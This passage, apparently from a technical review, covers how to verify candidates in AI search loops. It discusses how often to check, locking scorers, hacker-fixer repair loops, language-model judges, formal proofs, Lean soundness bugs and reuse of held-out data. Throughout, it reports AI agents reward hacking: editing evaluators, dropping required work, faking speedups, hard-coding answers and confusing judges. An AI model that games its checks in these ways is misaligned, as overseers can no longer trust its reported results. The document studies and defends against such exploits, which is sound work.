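The assumption about scores can also fail. The very highest scores may belong to answers that exploit the scorer, as in the earlier examples with rare, enormous errors. Dughmi and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, since the one correct answer could otherwise be anywhere in the list. A misleading score only wastes verifications if the verifier is exact, but it can do more harm if the verifier is weak, because some wrong answers that get high scores also pass the verifier, and the ranking puts them near the top.

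### How often to check an unfinished answer

Beam search checks partial answers too, normally after every reasoning step. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that is too often. They found that in more than half of cases, a verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps.

In their method, the search writes several alternatives for the next step, keeps the best, and then extends only those for g − 1 steps before it branches and checks again. Setting g = 1 gives ordinary beam search. With b alternatives at each branching point, the work for each step of a surviving answer is

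(g − 1 + b)/g steps generated and b/g verifier calls.

For b = 4, raising g from 1 to 3 halves the amount of generation and cuts verifier calls to a third. Most of the saving comes from generating fewer alternatives, because generation uses most of the compute in this setup.

A strong maths model with a small verifier did best when the verifier checked every third step (g = 3). On MATH-500 it reached about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the compute that ordinary beam search needed to reach 87.5%. A weaker general model did best when the verifier checked every step. With large budgets, using a large verifier every second step also worked better than using a small one at every step.

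Chen and colleagues then used 250 other problems to choose a separate g for each level of difficulty. With 128 samples per question, this gave 89.9% accuracy, against 89.3% for beam search, and used 46% of the compute. On 500 questions, a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance, but the compute saving is real. It depends on knowing how hard each problem is, and most new tasks don't come with the difficulty labels that this benchmark has.

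The evidence conflicts on how often to check hard problems. Within MATH-500, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on the AIME, a more difficult competition, less frequent checks often did better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the verifier may judge single steps less reliably on AIME problems, which fits the finding by Fadeeva and colleagues that step-by-step guidance can backfire outside a verifier's training data. If so, checking less often saves money and gives the search fewer chances to exploit the verifier's errors, although a mistake in an early step then goes uncaught for longer.

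### Planning the split from a pilot

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, chooses the number of samples, the models and the amount of verification together. It uses a pilot set of tasks with known answers to estimate how often each model is right and how often the verifier errs. It then puts these estimates into the success formula given earlier and picks the plan with the highest predicted success for the budget.

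On new tasks, the plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. The rule "use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH because a small budget didn't cover even one sample from that model, while three samples from a small model solved 36% of the problems. Asking judges nine times instead of once made no real difference on MATH-500, but it added 4.8 points on GPQA with 64 samples per question.

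Verification can even make things worse. With a single attempt at each SWE-bench issue, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of them. When a language model screened the patches and discarded the doubtful ones, the rate fell to 25.1%, because some of those patches were correct and no second attempt replaced them. SPLIT used no screening for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four. (This counts a missing answer as no better than a wrong one. Where wrong patches do real harm, screening may be worthwhile even for a single attempt.)

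SPLIT can choose a good plan even when its predictions of success are inaccurate. On MATH, its predictions were off by up to 11 points on average, but the plan it chose lost only about half a point because most of the error affected all plans equally.

When checks are slow, the pilot takes too much compute for many teams. Labelling 32 samples for each of 50 tasks takes 1,600 reliable verdicts. At ten GPU-hours each, that is 16,000 GPU-hours, or 16 times the whole budget in the running example. The method suits teams that will handle many similar tasks, or that can get the true answers for a pilot with less compute. Planning adds no new way to exploit the verifier, but if the pilot's labels come from weak tests, SPLIT will choose the plan that passes those tests most often.

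### More runs or longer runs

An evolutionary search can use its checks on one long run or on several short ones. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three search systems on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 rounds for each system on each task. They used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every mix of fewer runs and fewer rounds.

No single combination of number of runs and rounds per run was best. The system EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22, both on a task about scheduling requests to language models with a tenth of the budget. The number of runs also changed how the systems ranked. On a task about sending data between clouds, EvoX came last with one run and first with forty. Most published comparisons use between one and three runs, so some of their rankings may be accidental.

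Short runs also help when checks are slow, because separate runs can be done in parallel. Forty runs of 40 rounds use as many checks as eight runs of 200, but with enough machines they finish in a fifth of the time.

More runs also give a search more chances to find a fault in the verifier. In one task, the goal was to order the 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they finished as early as possible. The validity check rejected schedules that listed a transaction twice, but not schedules that left transactions out. A third system, AdaEvolve, produced a program that scheduled only one transaction per workload and skipped the other 297. The program scored 21,277, more than four times the best earlier result.

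Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs ended this way, so a single run had a 5% chance of producing the exploit, and three runs had about a 15% chance. The exploit also inflated AdaEvolve's average score of 4,766, the highest in the table for single runs. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, below both rivals. Oved and colleagues also found that AdaEvolve gained nothing on this task after 40 rounds, but that may only be because the exploit had appeared by then and left nothing to improve.

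A fourfold jump at least gives someone a reason to look at the code, but a 13% gain looks like ordinary progress. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored 4,973, which is 13% more than the best program that scheduled them all.

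## Building verifiers that are harder to exploit

One extra rule, that every transaction must appear, would have stopped the scheduling exploits. A rule that a sorting program must return every item it received would have stopped GenProg's empty list. But missing rules are only one weakness, and each of the usual defences covers a different one:

| Measure | What it stops | What can still get through |
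|---|---|---|
| Scoring in a separate process, with files the candidate cannot read or change | Altered timers, edited tests, copied answers | Wrong output that the scoring code accepts |
| New random inputs for each check | Stored answers, special code for known inputs | Errors on rare inputs |
| Checks on required properties of the output | Skipped work, broken constraints | Violations of any property not on the list |
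| Repeated runs | Lucky measurements, output that depends on leftover memory | Exploits that work every time |
| A limit that no honest solution could beat | Impossible scores | False gains below the limit |

### Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, turns several of these measures into instructions for people who write evaluators:

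- Put the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see.
- Confirm that the code outside the editable block is unchanged.
- Reject programs that use certain functions, such as those that reach the operating system or inspect other code.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Suspect any program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably hard-coded the answer.

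Several of these checks have obvious gaps. A list of banned functions covers only what whoever wrote it thought of, and Lin and colleagues found kernels with compiled code hidden in ordinary text. Running a program twice catches output that varies. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that appeared to be 104 times as fast as PyTorch but was reading garbage from memory. It passed every check until the company added one for repeatability. That kind of check would still miss a table of stored answers, which gives the same output every time.

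The guidance also recommends fixed random seeds, which make the evaluator draw the same "random" inputs in every round. Results are then reproducible, and differences between two programs' scores come from the programs rather than the draw. But a search that tests programs on the same inputs thousands of times can overfit to them, as happened when Hu and Tang reused 16 questions. Google Cloud recommends validating the winners on other data after the experiment, but by then the search may have used its evaluation budget on overfitted programs. An alternative is to draw an unpredictable seed each round, record it, and run parent and offspring on the same new inputs. The results are still reproducible, but the parents have to run again, which can double the number of evaluations.

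Penalties for broken constraints can also be exploited. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends expressing even hard constraints as soft penalties, because a graded score helps the search identify programs that are close to valid. The other guide warns that AlphaEvolve may get a higher score by breaking the constraint and taking the penalty, and recommends giving the penalty a much larger weight.

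The scheduling task shows how hard it is to choose the penalty weight. The best complete schedule scored about 4,400. A penalty of 20 points per missing transaction would have pushed the program that dropped 45 transactions below that score, but the program that dropped 297 would still have scored about 15,300. Pushing that program below the best complete schedule would have taken at least 57 points per transaction. Even a flat deduction of 10,000 points, a figure that Google Cloud suggests, would have left it in first place with about 11,300. A safer design uses the graded score only to choose parents and never counts an invalid program as the best result.

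### Locking the scorer and the data

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured which safeguards stop which kinds of cheating. Their agents had to improve models that predict credit risk, classify images or identify the sentiment of a sentence. An agent could cheat by tampering with the script that reports the model's accuracy or by training the model on the test data. The second method, called leakage, produces a high score even when the script is intact, because the model does answer the test examples correctly.

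They first ran scripted tampering and leakage attacks, with 120 runs per setting for each of two language models. Without protection, both attacks worked every time. Scoring with a clean copy of the script, kept outside the agent's workspace, stopped all of the tampering but none of the leakage. Denying access to the test files during training did the opposite, and combining the two protections stopped every attack.

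When the agents acted freely, they tried to change the evaluator in 50% of runs and never touched the test data. The rate was exactly 50% for both models, and the experiment used two agent designs equally often, so one design may have always edited the evaluator and the other never. Scoring with the clean copy made these edits harmless, but it also made the median run 25% to 31% longer, so a search with a fixed time budget would test about 20% to 24% fewer candidates. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the two locks together added about 2% to the running time. Atinafu and Cohen attribute most of the difference to extra evaluations in the runs where agents were editing files.

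The two language models were TinyLlama and a small Qwen model, and neither gives much evidence of what a current agent would try. The file lock can also miss files that the agent's code reads through a separate process.

Thaman tested hardening on more capable models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The hardened version of the benchmark randomised intermediate outputs, verified each step, protected the files used in scoring and gave agents access to fewer files. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the scoring files was the most effective single measure and cut exploits by 41.5%, while restricting file access cut them by 36.9%. The original version was set up like many public benchmarks, so other teams could expect similar gains from fairly ordinary engineering.

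### Attacking the verifier in advance

A team can also test the verifier for flaws before the search starts by giving it answers known to be wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this with small verifiers that contain deliberate bugs. One of them checked tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks a program to do something. When it checked only that the required fields were present, it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced that to 374, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 187. Three further checks on format removed the rest. For maths answers, requiring a clearly marked final answer removed 72 of 100 false positives, while a check for contradictory answers removed none.

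The zeros at the end of these sequences are limited evidence, because Ray planted the bugs and then wrote the checks that fix them. The test of existing software is more informative. Math-Verify, a widely used answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct answers. But it failed to read 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for Math-Verify, so on other data it might reject correct answers in unusual formats.

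Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated both the attacks on verifiers and the repairs. They first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. They instructed three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass each task without solving it or seeing the scoring code. At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). Like Rajan's audit, this one measures how weak the tests are.

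Many tasks had more than one hole. One asked for a virtual display that supports three screen sizes, and agents passed it with empty software packages, with a dummy process, or with a fake program that printed the expected sizes. Closing any one of these leaves the others open, so the method works in rounds:

1. Attack. A "hacker" agent gets up to three tries at passing the verifier without doing the task.
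2. Repair. If it succeeds, a "fixer" agent edits the verifier to block the exploit.
3. Validate. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. The repair stays only if the solver passes.

The loop ends after the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. The hacker and the fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, but the hacker could read the verifier's code. When many tasks shared scoring code, a fix to that code for one task also applied to the others.

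Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired verifiers with stronger models:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: published exploits, carried out by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest attempts accepted (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench: published exploits, carried out by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
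| Terminal Bench: Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest attempts accepted (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result depended on a step outside the loop. To save time, the loop used a fixed reference solution as its solver, and that solution never called the standard function for loading custom GPU code. The fixer blocked that function along with the exploits, and the reference still passed. As a result, the loop's final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt. Zhong and colleagues got the 98% by showing the fixer the failed honest attempts afterwards and having it loosen the rules. When the verifier from round five was loosened in the same way, the success rate of published exploits rose from 5% to 41%, which means that much of its apparent security had come from rejecting everything. By round eight, the verifier could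 be loosened without letting attacks back in.

The zeros also depend on a threshold, because an attack counted only if it produced a reported speedup of at least 12-fold. A kernel that faked a threefold gain would not appear in the table. And the evaluation used only one KernelBench task, although all 100 tasks of its type share the same verifier.

Reading the verifier's code helped the hacker a lot. In one case, the hacker raised the speedup ratio to 93,862 by slowing down the reference program. None of 49 attempts without the code found this exploit. When the hacker worked without the code and fixes didn't spread between tasks, the loop stopped after two rounds, and Opus 4.7's own attacks on the result succeeded 61% of the time, the same as before.

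The results on Terminal Bench are probably closer to what most teams would see, because its tasks have little in common. More than a third of the published exploits still worked against the repaired verifiers, which also rejected some legitimate solutions. For example, one program added a standard correction to a statistical model, but the new test was written for the plain version. Some tasks can't be repaired. In one, the agent must overwrite a file securely before deleting it, but the result looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

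### Rules from a live competition

KernelGuard protects public competitions for fast GPU code against exploits. People and agents submit entries to these competitions and can read the evaluation code. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe KernelGuard's three layers: fixed rules written by experts, a conservative check against the hardware's limits, and a language model that inspects the code. When the language model flags a new exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes a fixed rule, so later copies take almost no effort to catch.

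In three competitions on AMD chips, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after KernelGuard was added, though even 152 hacked entries could fill the top of a leaderboard. The competitions had far more submissions than any of the laboratory tests, and these came from real competitors. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so the later entrants may have differed from the earlier ones, or known tricks may have stopped being worth submitting. Both figures also exclude undetected exploits.

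### Language models as judges

A language model that grades answers reads text written by the system it is grading, so isolating its code doesn't stop that text from manipulating it. One defence is to give the model less to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark where agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. Ordinary code checks the order and timing of the agent's actions and compares exact details, such as which email it replied to. A language model judges only free text, such as the wording of the reply. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging the whole attempt.

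The combined verifier still failed when Froger and colleagues used it to train an agent. In search tasks, the only action to check is the agent's final message, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the language model judge. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated code, which confused the judge into accepting it. A general check on the style of the text stopped the exploit in later training runs. That check also relies on a language model's judgement, so it may have flaws of its own.

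With limited time for repairs, it helps to know which flaw a model will find first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven judges on 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as stray symbols or bare assertions of correctness. Their prediction rests on a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of this kind × share of those that the judge accepts.

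Each training step used 256 answers. If a model gives one kind of worthless answer 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, that kind receives about 0.7 rewards per step. Another kind that the model gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time receives about 3.1. Answers of the second kind should therefore dominate the model's answers first, even though the judge rejects a larger share of them.

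The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, each time starting with the flaw that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that flaw in six runs, and the model's habits alone predicted it in two. A judge's general accuracy did not predict whether models would exploit it. On hard problems, models exploited a judge with 98% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93% accuracy in only one.

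Fixing the flaw that the judge accepts most often can therefore be wasted effort. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked that flaw, but the model still exploited a different flaw, as it had before. In two others, they blocked the flaw that the model had exploited first, and the model began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the original.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which make up almost all of the problems in searches for new results. The training method compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one that earns a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

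The experiment made these habits far more common than they would naturally be. The 1.5-billion-parameter model produced such answers only 19 times in about 175,000, and it never exploited a judge until Lyu and colleagues added examples to its training data. It is unknown whether exposure also predicts tricks that a larger model invents, because nobody can measure the rate of a trick that isn't on the list.

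### Proofs and counterexamples

All of these measures let some wrong candidates pass. Exact verification rejects every candidate that fails to meet a precise statement of what it must do. A certificate, like the exact fractions in the work on matrix multiplication, is enough to verify a single answer, but verifying a program requires a guarantee that covers every possible input.

Take a function that should return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. A formal specification could require that for every x and y:

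- the result is at least x,
- the result is at least y, and
- the result equals x or y.

Counterexample-guided synthesis uses two programs to search for a function that meets a specification on every input. One proposes a candidate that works on all the inputs collected so far. The other, usually a solver for logical formulas, looks for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification and, if it finds one, adds it to the collection.

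| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x = 0, y = 1 | Returns 0, which is less than y |
| 2 | y | x = 1, y = 0 | Returns 0, which is less than x |
| 3 | x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | Returns 2, which is neither x nor y |
| 4 | x if x ≥ y, otherwise y | None | |

In the last round, the solver has only two cases to consider. If x ≥ y, the function returns x, which is at least x, at least y and equal to x. If x < y, it returns y, and the same argument applies. No counterexample can exist, so the function is proved correct. A fixed test suite made of the first two counterexamples would have accepted x + y. Here the tests adapt to each new candidate, and acceptance requires a proof, so a wrong program is rejected even if it passes every test collected so far.

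A proof checker such as Lean checks a proof that a person or, often, a language model has to supply, rather than searching for counterexamples. This approach suits programs too complicated for a solver to verify alone.

*LARK* used Lean to prove that GPU kernels give correct results. *KernelArmor* (2026) proves only that a kernel doesn't access memory it shouldn't and that its parallel threads don't interfere with one another. A kernel can meet both conditions and still compute the wrong answer, but violations of these conditions are hard to find by testing because they may appear only occasionally. With a solver inside the optimisation loop, every run produced a verified kernel, and the kernels kept 99% of the average speedup achieved without the verification requirement.

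### What a proof costs

The cost of finding a proof varies widely. *VERITAS* (2026) spent less than one cent per theorem on a benchmark of 244 mathematical theorems, including those it failed to prove. For software, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) allowed up to $30 and five hours per function. It found that coding agents could prove, for under 50 cents each, some functions that an older method couldn't prove for $5. *LARK* capped spending at $50 to $200 per kernel, depending on the model and task.

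Verifying a whole system can take a lot of work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system. The agents ran for a total of 2,153 hours, wrote 235 million tokens, and received about 6,000 prompts from the two authors.

Proving 1,000 candidates in a search would cost $500 at 50 cents per proof, but $100,000 at $100 per proof. At the higher price, it would make sense to prove only the finalists, as the last stage of a cascade. Each new candidate generally needs a new proof, although parts of an earlier proof may carry over if the change is small.

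Writing the specification also takes compute. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents fixed real software issues and proved the fixes correct with Nagini, a verifier for Python. An unaided attempt at a fix used about 200,000 input tokens, compared with 438,000 when the agent also had to write a specification and prove that the fix met it. Supplying the specification reduced the latter figure to 376,000.

Proof attempts often fail, and a failed proof of a correct program is a false negative. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), six models with ten calls each together solved 263 of 423 verification problems.

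### Proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose a specification for the larger of two numbers omits the last condition, that the result equals x or y. The function |x| + |y| then satisfies the specification, because its result is never less than either number. Lean would accept a valid proof of this, even though the function returns 8 for x = 3 and y = 5. A specification can also be too strict. If it requires a result that is greater than both x and y and also equals one of them, no program can satisfy it.

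Such mistakes are common even in benchmark specifications written by experts. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with specifications in Lean. Using agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, they found arguably wrong specifications for 80 of the problems. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Earlier work had tested the specifications automatically on sample inputs and flagged only 18.

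The agents had much less trouble with the proofs. On the problems with sound specifications, the best of them wrote programs and proved them correct up to 92% of the time. In CLEVER's original evaluation, no system had completed more than one of the 161 problems from start to finish.

CLEVER also asks models to write their own specification and prove it equivalent to the official one. Sosso and colleagues point out that a specification no program can satisfy passes this check if the official one is also impossible to satisfy, because the two are then logically equivalent. The check also rejects reasonable specifications when the English description has more than one sensible reading, which they found in 13 further problems.

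A language model that sees the code when it writes a specification can copy the code's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a description of a task together with an incorrect program. Sometimes a model wrote a specification that the incorrect program satisfied. In more than half of these cases, and 82% of them for GPT-5.5, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. The other specifications were too weak, like the assertion in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) that a list has a length of at least zero. A team that has a model write specifications should therefore do it before the search begins, from the description alone.

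A team can also test the specification. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) runs each specification on sample outputs that a trusted program has labelled right or wrong, and revises it until it classifies them all correctly. In the example above, the pair (3, 5) with the result 8 would expose the missing condition. This method has the same limits as ordinary testing, but a specification is often much shorter than the program, and the team needs to get it right only once for the whole search.

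### Errors outside the proof

A proof covers only the code it is about. AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. (This theorem alone would also hold for a program that copies the data without compressing it.) kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports testing this version with 105 million generated inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they crashed the unverified part that reads archive files and exposed a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on.

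The proof checker can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, a project posted online appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small core that makes the final check of every proof. The same flaw made it possible to prove that 0 = 1. A second, independently written checker also accepted the false proof. Lean's developers had a fix within a day of the diagnosis. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made Lean display a bogus proof of a few lines as checked.

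Such flaws are rare compared with weak tests, and someone writing a proof in good faith is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. A search that rewards accepted proofs is more likely to find a flaw. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more cases because AI systems are good at exploiting such flaws. Brossard advises anyone who relies on Lean for security to recheck existing proofs with the repaired kernel. Rechecking takes far less work than finding the proofs did, but it is possible only if the search saved them.

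## Screening accepted candidates and limiting the search

Repairing a verifier removes only the faults that someone has found. A team can deal with the rest by screening the candidates that the verifier accepts, or by restricting the search so that it has fewer chances to exploit a fault. Screening uses part of the budget, and restrictions can exclude good candidates.

### Why held-out checks wear out

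A held-out check gives a fair estimate as long as nothing in the search depends on its results, as when a team measures the final winner once and stops. If the team dislikes the result and revises the search, the next measurement on the same data is no longer independent. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) therefore treats any held-out result that guides a revision as ordinary feedback and requires new held-out data for the revised version.

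Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated how badly this can go wrong. An analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a label of +1 or −1. All the values were random, so no classifier could truly be right more than half the time. The analyst then built one as follows:

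1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label, in both sets.
2. Keep the attributes whose correlations have the same sign in both sets and are larger than one standard deviation of chance variation.
3. Let the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations vote on the label.

The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set because many small chance correlations added up. A random correlation exceeds one standard deviation in a given direction about 16% of the time, so 2 × 0.16² ≈ 5% of the attributes, or about 500, survive the second step. Each survivor has an average correlation of only 0.015 with the held-out labels. Together, the 500 shift the classifier's total by about 7.6 towards the right answer. The total has a random spread of √500 ≈ 22, so the classifier is right about 63% of the time. On new data the shift disappears and accuracy returns to 50%.

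The damage depends on how much the search learns. Suppose it receives k yes-or-no answers from a held-out set of n cases. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, so the search can end with at most 2^k different candidates. For one candidate chosen in advance, with scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the held-out score is wrong by more than τ is at most 2exp(−2nτ²). The chance that any of the 2^k candidates has such an error is at most 2^k times as large. At 95% confidence, this gives a margin of

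τ = √((k ln 2 + ln 40) / (2n)).

With 5,000 held-out cases, the margin is 1.9 percentage points if the search receives no answers, 6.2 points after 50 answers and 26 points after 1,000. Gallego's bound for GPU kernels uses the same argument.

### Making a held-out set last longer

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the search and the held-out data. When the search asks about a candidate, Thresholdout compares the candidate's training and held-out scores. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, which the search already knows. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering. (It also adds noise to the threshold.)

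The search can therefore ask many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, n, but B, the limit on questions that expose overfitting, must grow a little more slowly than n². But to guarantee answers within ten points at 95% confidence with B = 10, the theorem requires about 17 million held-out cases for 1,000 questions and about 28 million for a million questions. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use. In their simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with much looser settings and only 10,000 held-out cases.

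*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine learning competitions. The leaderboard shows an entrant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of 0.01, an entrant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many entries they submit. After k submissions, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can produce an error that grows as √(k/n).

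The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the combined guess should score about 61% on an ordinary leaderboard, although its true accuracy is still 50%. Blum and Hardt found that the Ladder's error under this attack was no larger than expected from the luckiest single guess, which is about 2.6 points in this example.

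The Ladder doesn't register improvements smaller than its margin, so if the margin is one point, a search that improves by 0.3 points gets no signal. Parallel searches also weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of held-out data must grow in proportion to the number of accounts that one entrant controls. By the same reasoning, 40 parallel runs should share one Ladder instead of having one each.

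### How much reuse matters in practice

These limits guard against the worst case, which ordinary searches seldom approach. When Blum and Hardt recomputed the scores from a real competition with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard produced nearly the same ranking, because the entrants had hardly overfitted.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found the same with AI agents. Claude agents improved machine learning models on eight datasets, using a validation set for feedback, and the models' validation scores stayed close to their scores on data the agents never used. The agents did equally well or slightly better when the only feedback on each submission was one bit, indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best. With 5,000 validation examples and caps of 50 submissions and seven improvements, one-bit feedback guarantees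 a gap between the two scores of at most 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. The measured gaps on the five classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

But every validation set in that experiment had at least 5,000 examples, whereas Hu and Tang found large overestimates when their loop reused 16 questions. Small held-out sets also provide little information. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that improves AI agents and discloses only the pass rate on a frozen held-out set. In its largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is only two cases, but the paper presents the result as evidence that the improvement generalises.

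When each check takes hours, a team can't check thousands of held-out cases, and the safest plan is to use the few it has only once. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls this certifying after the search, as opposed to constraining the search while it runs. The drawback is that the team discovers a failure only after the budget is used up.

Neither approach catches an exploit that works on every input, such as an altered timer.

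### Held-out tests, judging models and file monitoring

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares three ways to detect cheating by coding agents. The agents attempted 154 hard contest problems, with the test cases and the testing script in a folder they could edit. The three methods were running held-out tests (30% of each problem's tests, up to ten), having language models judge the final code, and recording any change to the test files. A person then reviewed the flagged submissions.

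On nine of the problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contained mistakes. On the other 145, the agents (Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro) made 435 submissions:

| Detector | What it flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Nine programs that had passed the visible tests: two with hard-coded answers, three with shortcuts that work only for some inputs, and four honest attempts | Three more programs with shortcuts passed every test |
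| GPT-5 as a judge (Codex and Claude submissions only) | All the known hacks | One false alarm |
| File monitoring | One edited testing script and a few deleted ones, all by Gemini | The submitted programs were all correct, and the method can't detect hard-coded answers |

Gabor and colleagues conclude that judging models work very well and that held-out tests add little. That is a fair reading for someone studying cheating, but a search team needs programs that work. The held-out tests correctly rejected the four honest attempts, because three were too slow and one missed an edge case. A judge that checks only for cheating would accept them.

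The evidence for the judge is also limited. The Codex and Claude submissions contained 12 confirmed hacks, most of them on the nine faulty problems. GPT-5 missed two hacks on those problems and raised two false alarms. It made no errors on the other problems, but they contained only about four hacks, and a judge that misses half of all hacks would catch all four 6% of the time. Nobody reviewed most of the unflagged submissions, so hacks that every detector missed don't appear in the count.

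Judges do worse on larger tasks than on short contest programs. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's tests of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 runs were hacks. The judge missed 16.7% of the hacks and flagged 4.6% of the legitimate runs. At those rates it would flag about 15 hacks and 35 legitimate runs, so a search that discarded every flagged candidate would lose more than two legitimate candidates for each hack it removed.

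Another detector tests whether a different agent can reproduce a result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. The researchers then had a fresh agent rebuild each model from a description of at most 128 tokens, without the validation data. The rebuilt model fell short of the original in all 38 cases and in six of the other 64. The method needs no held-out data, but it requires rebuilding every model.

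### Screening inside a search

Vesper, an evolutionary search system by Ishibashi and colleagues, gives a parent program to a coding agent, which edits, runs and debugs it. After the evaluator scores the result, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it exploits the scoring function. Vesper removes flagged programs from the pool of parents. The screening agent always ran on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, an inexpensive model.

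Ishibashi and colleagues used the task of packing 26 circles and varied the model that wrote the programs, the use of screening, and whether agents could search a database of earlier attempts. Each condition had a budget of 40 million tokens and two runs. The table gives the average number of programs per run and the best score from either run.

| Model | Database | Programs with screening | Programs without screening | Share flagged | Best score with screening | Best score without screening |
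|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 452 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 742 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 101 | 110 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 90 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

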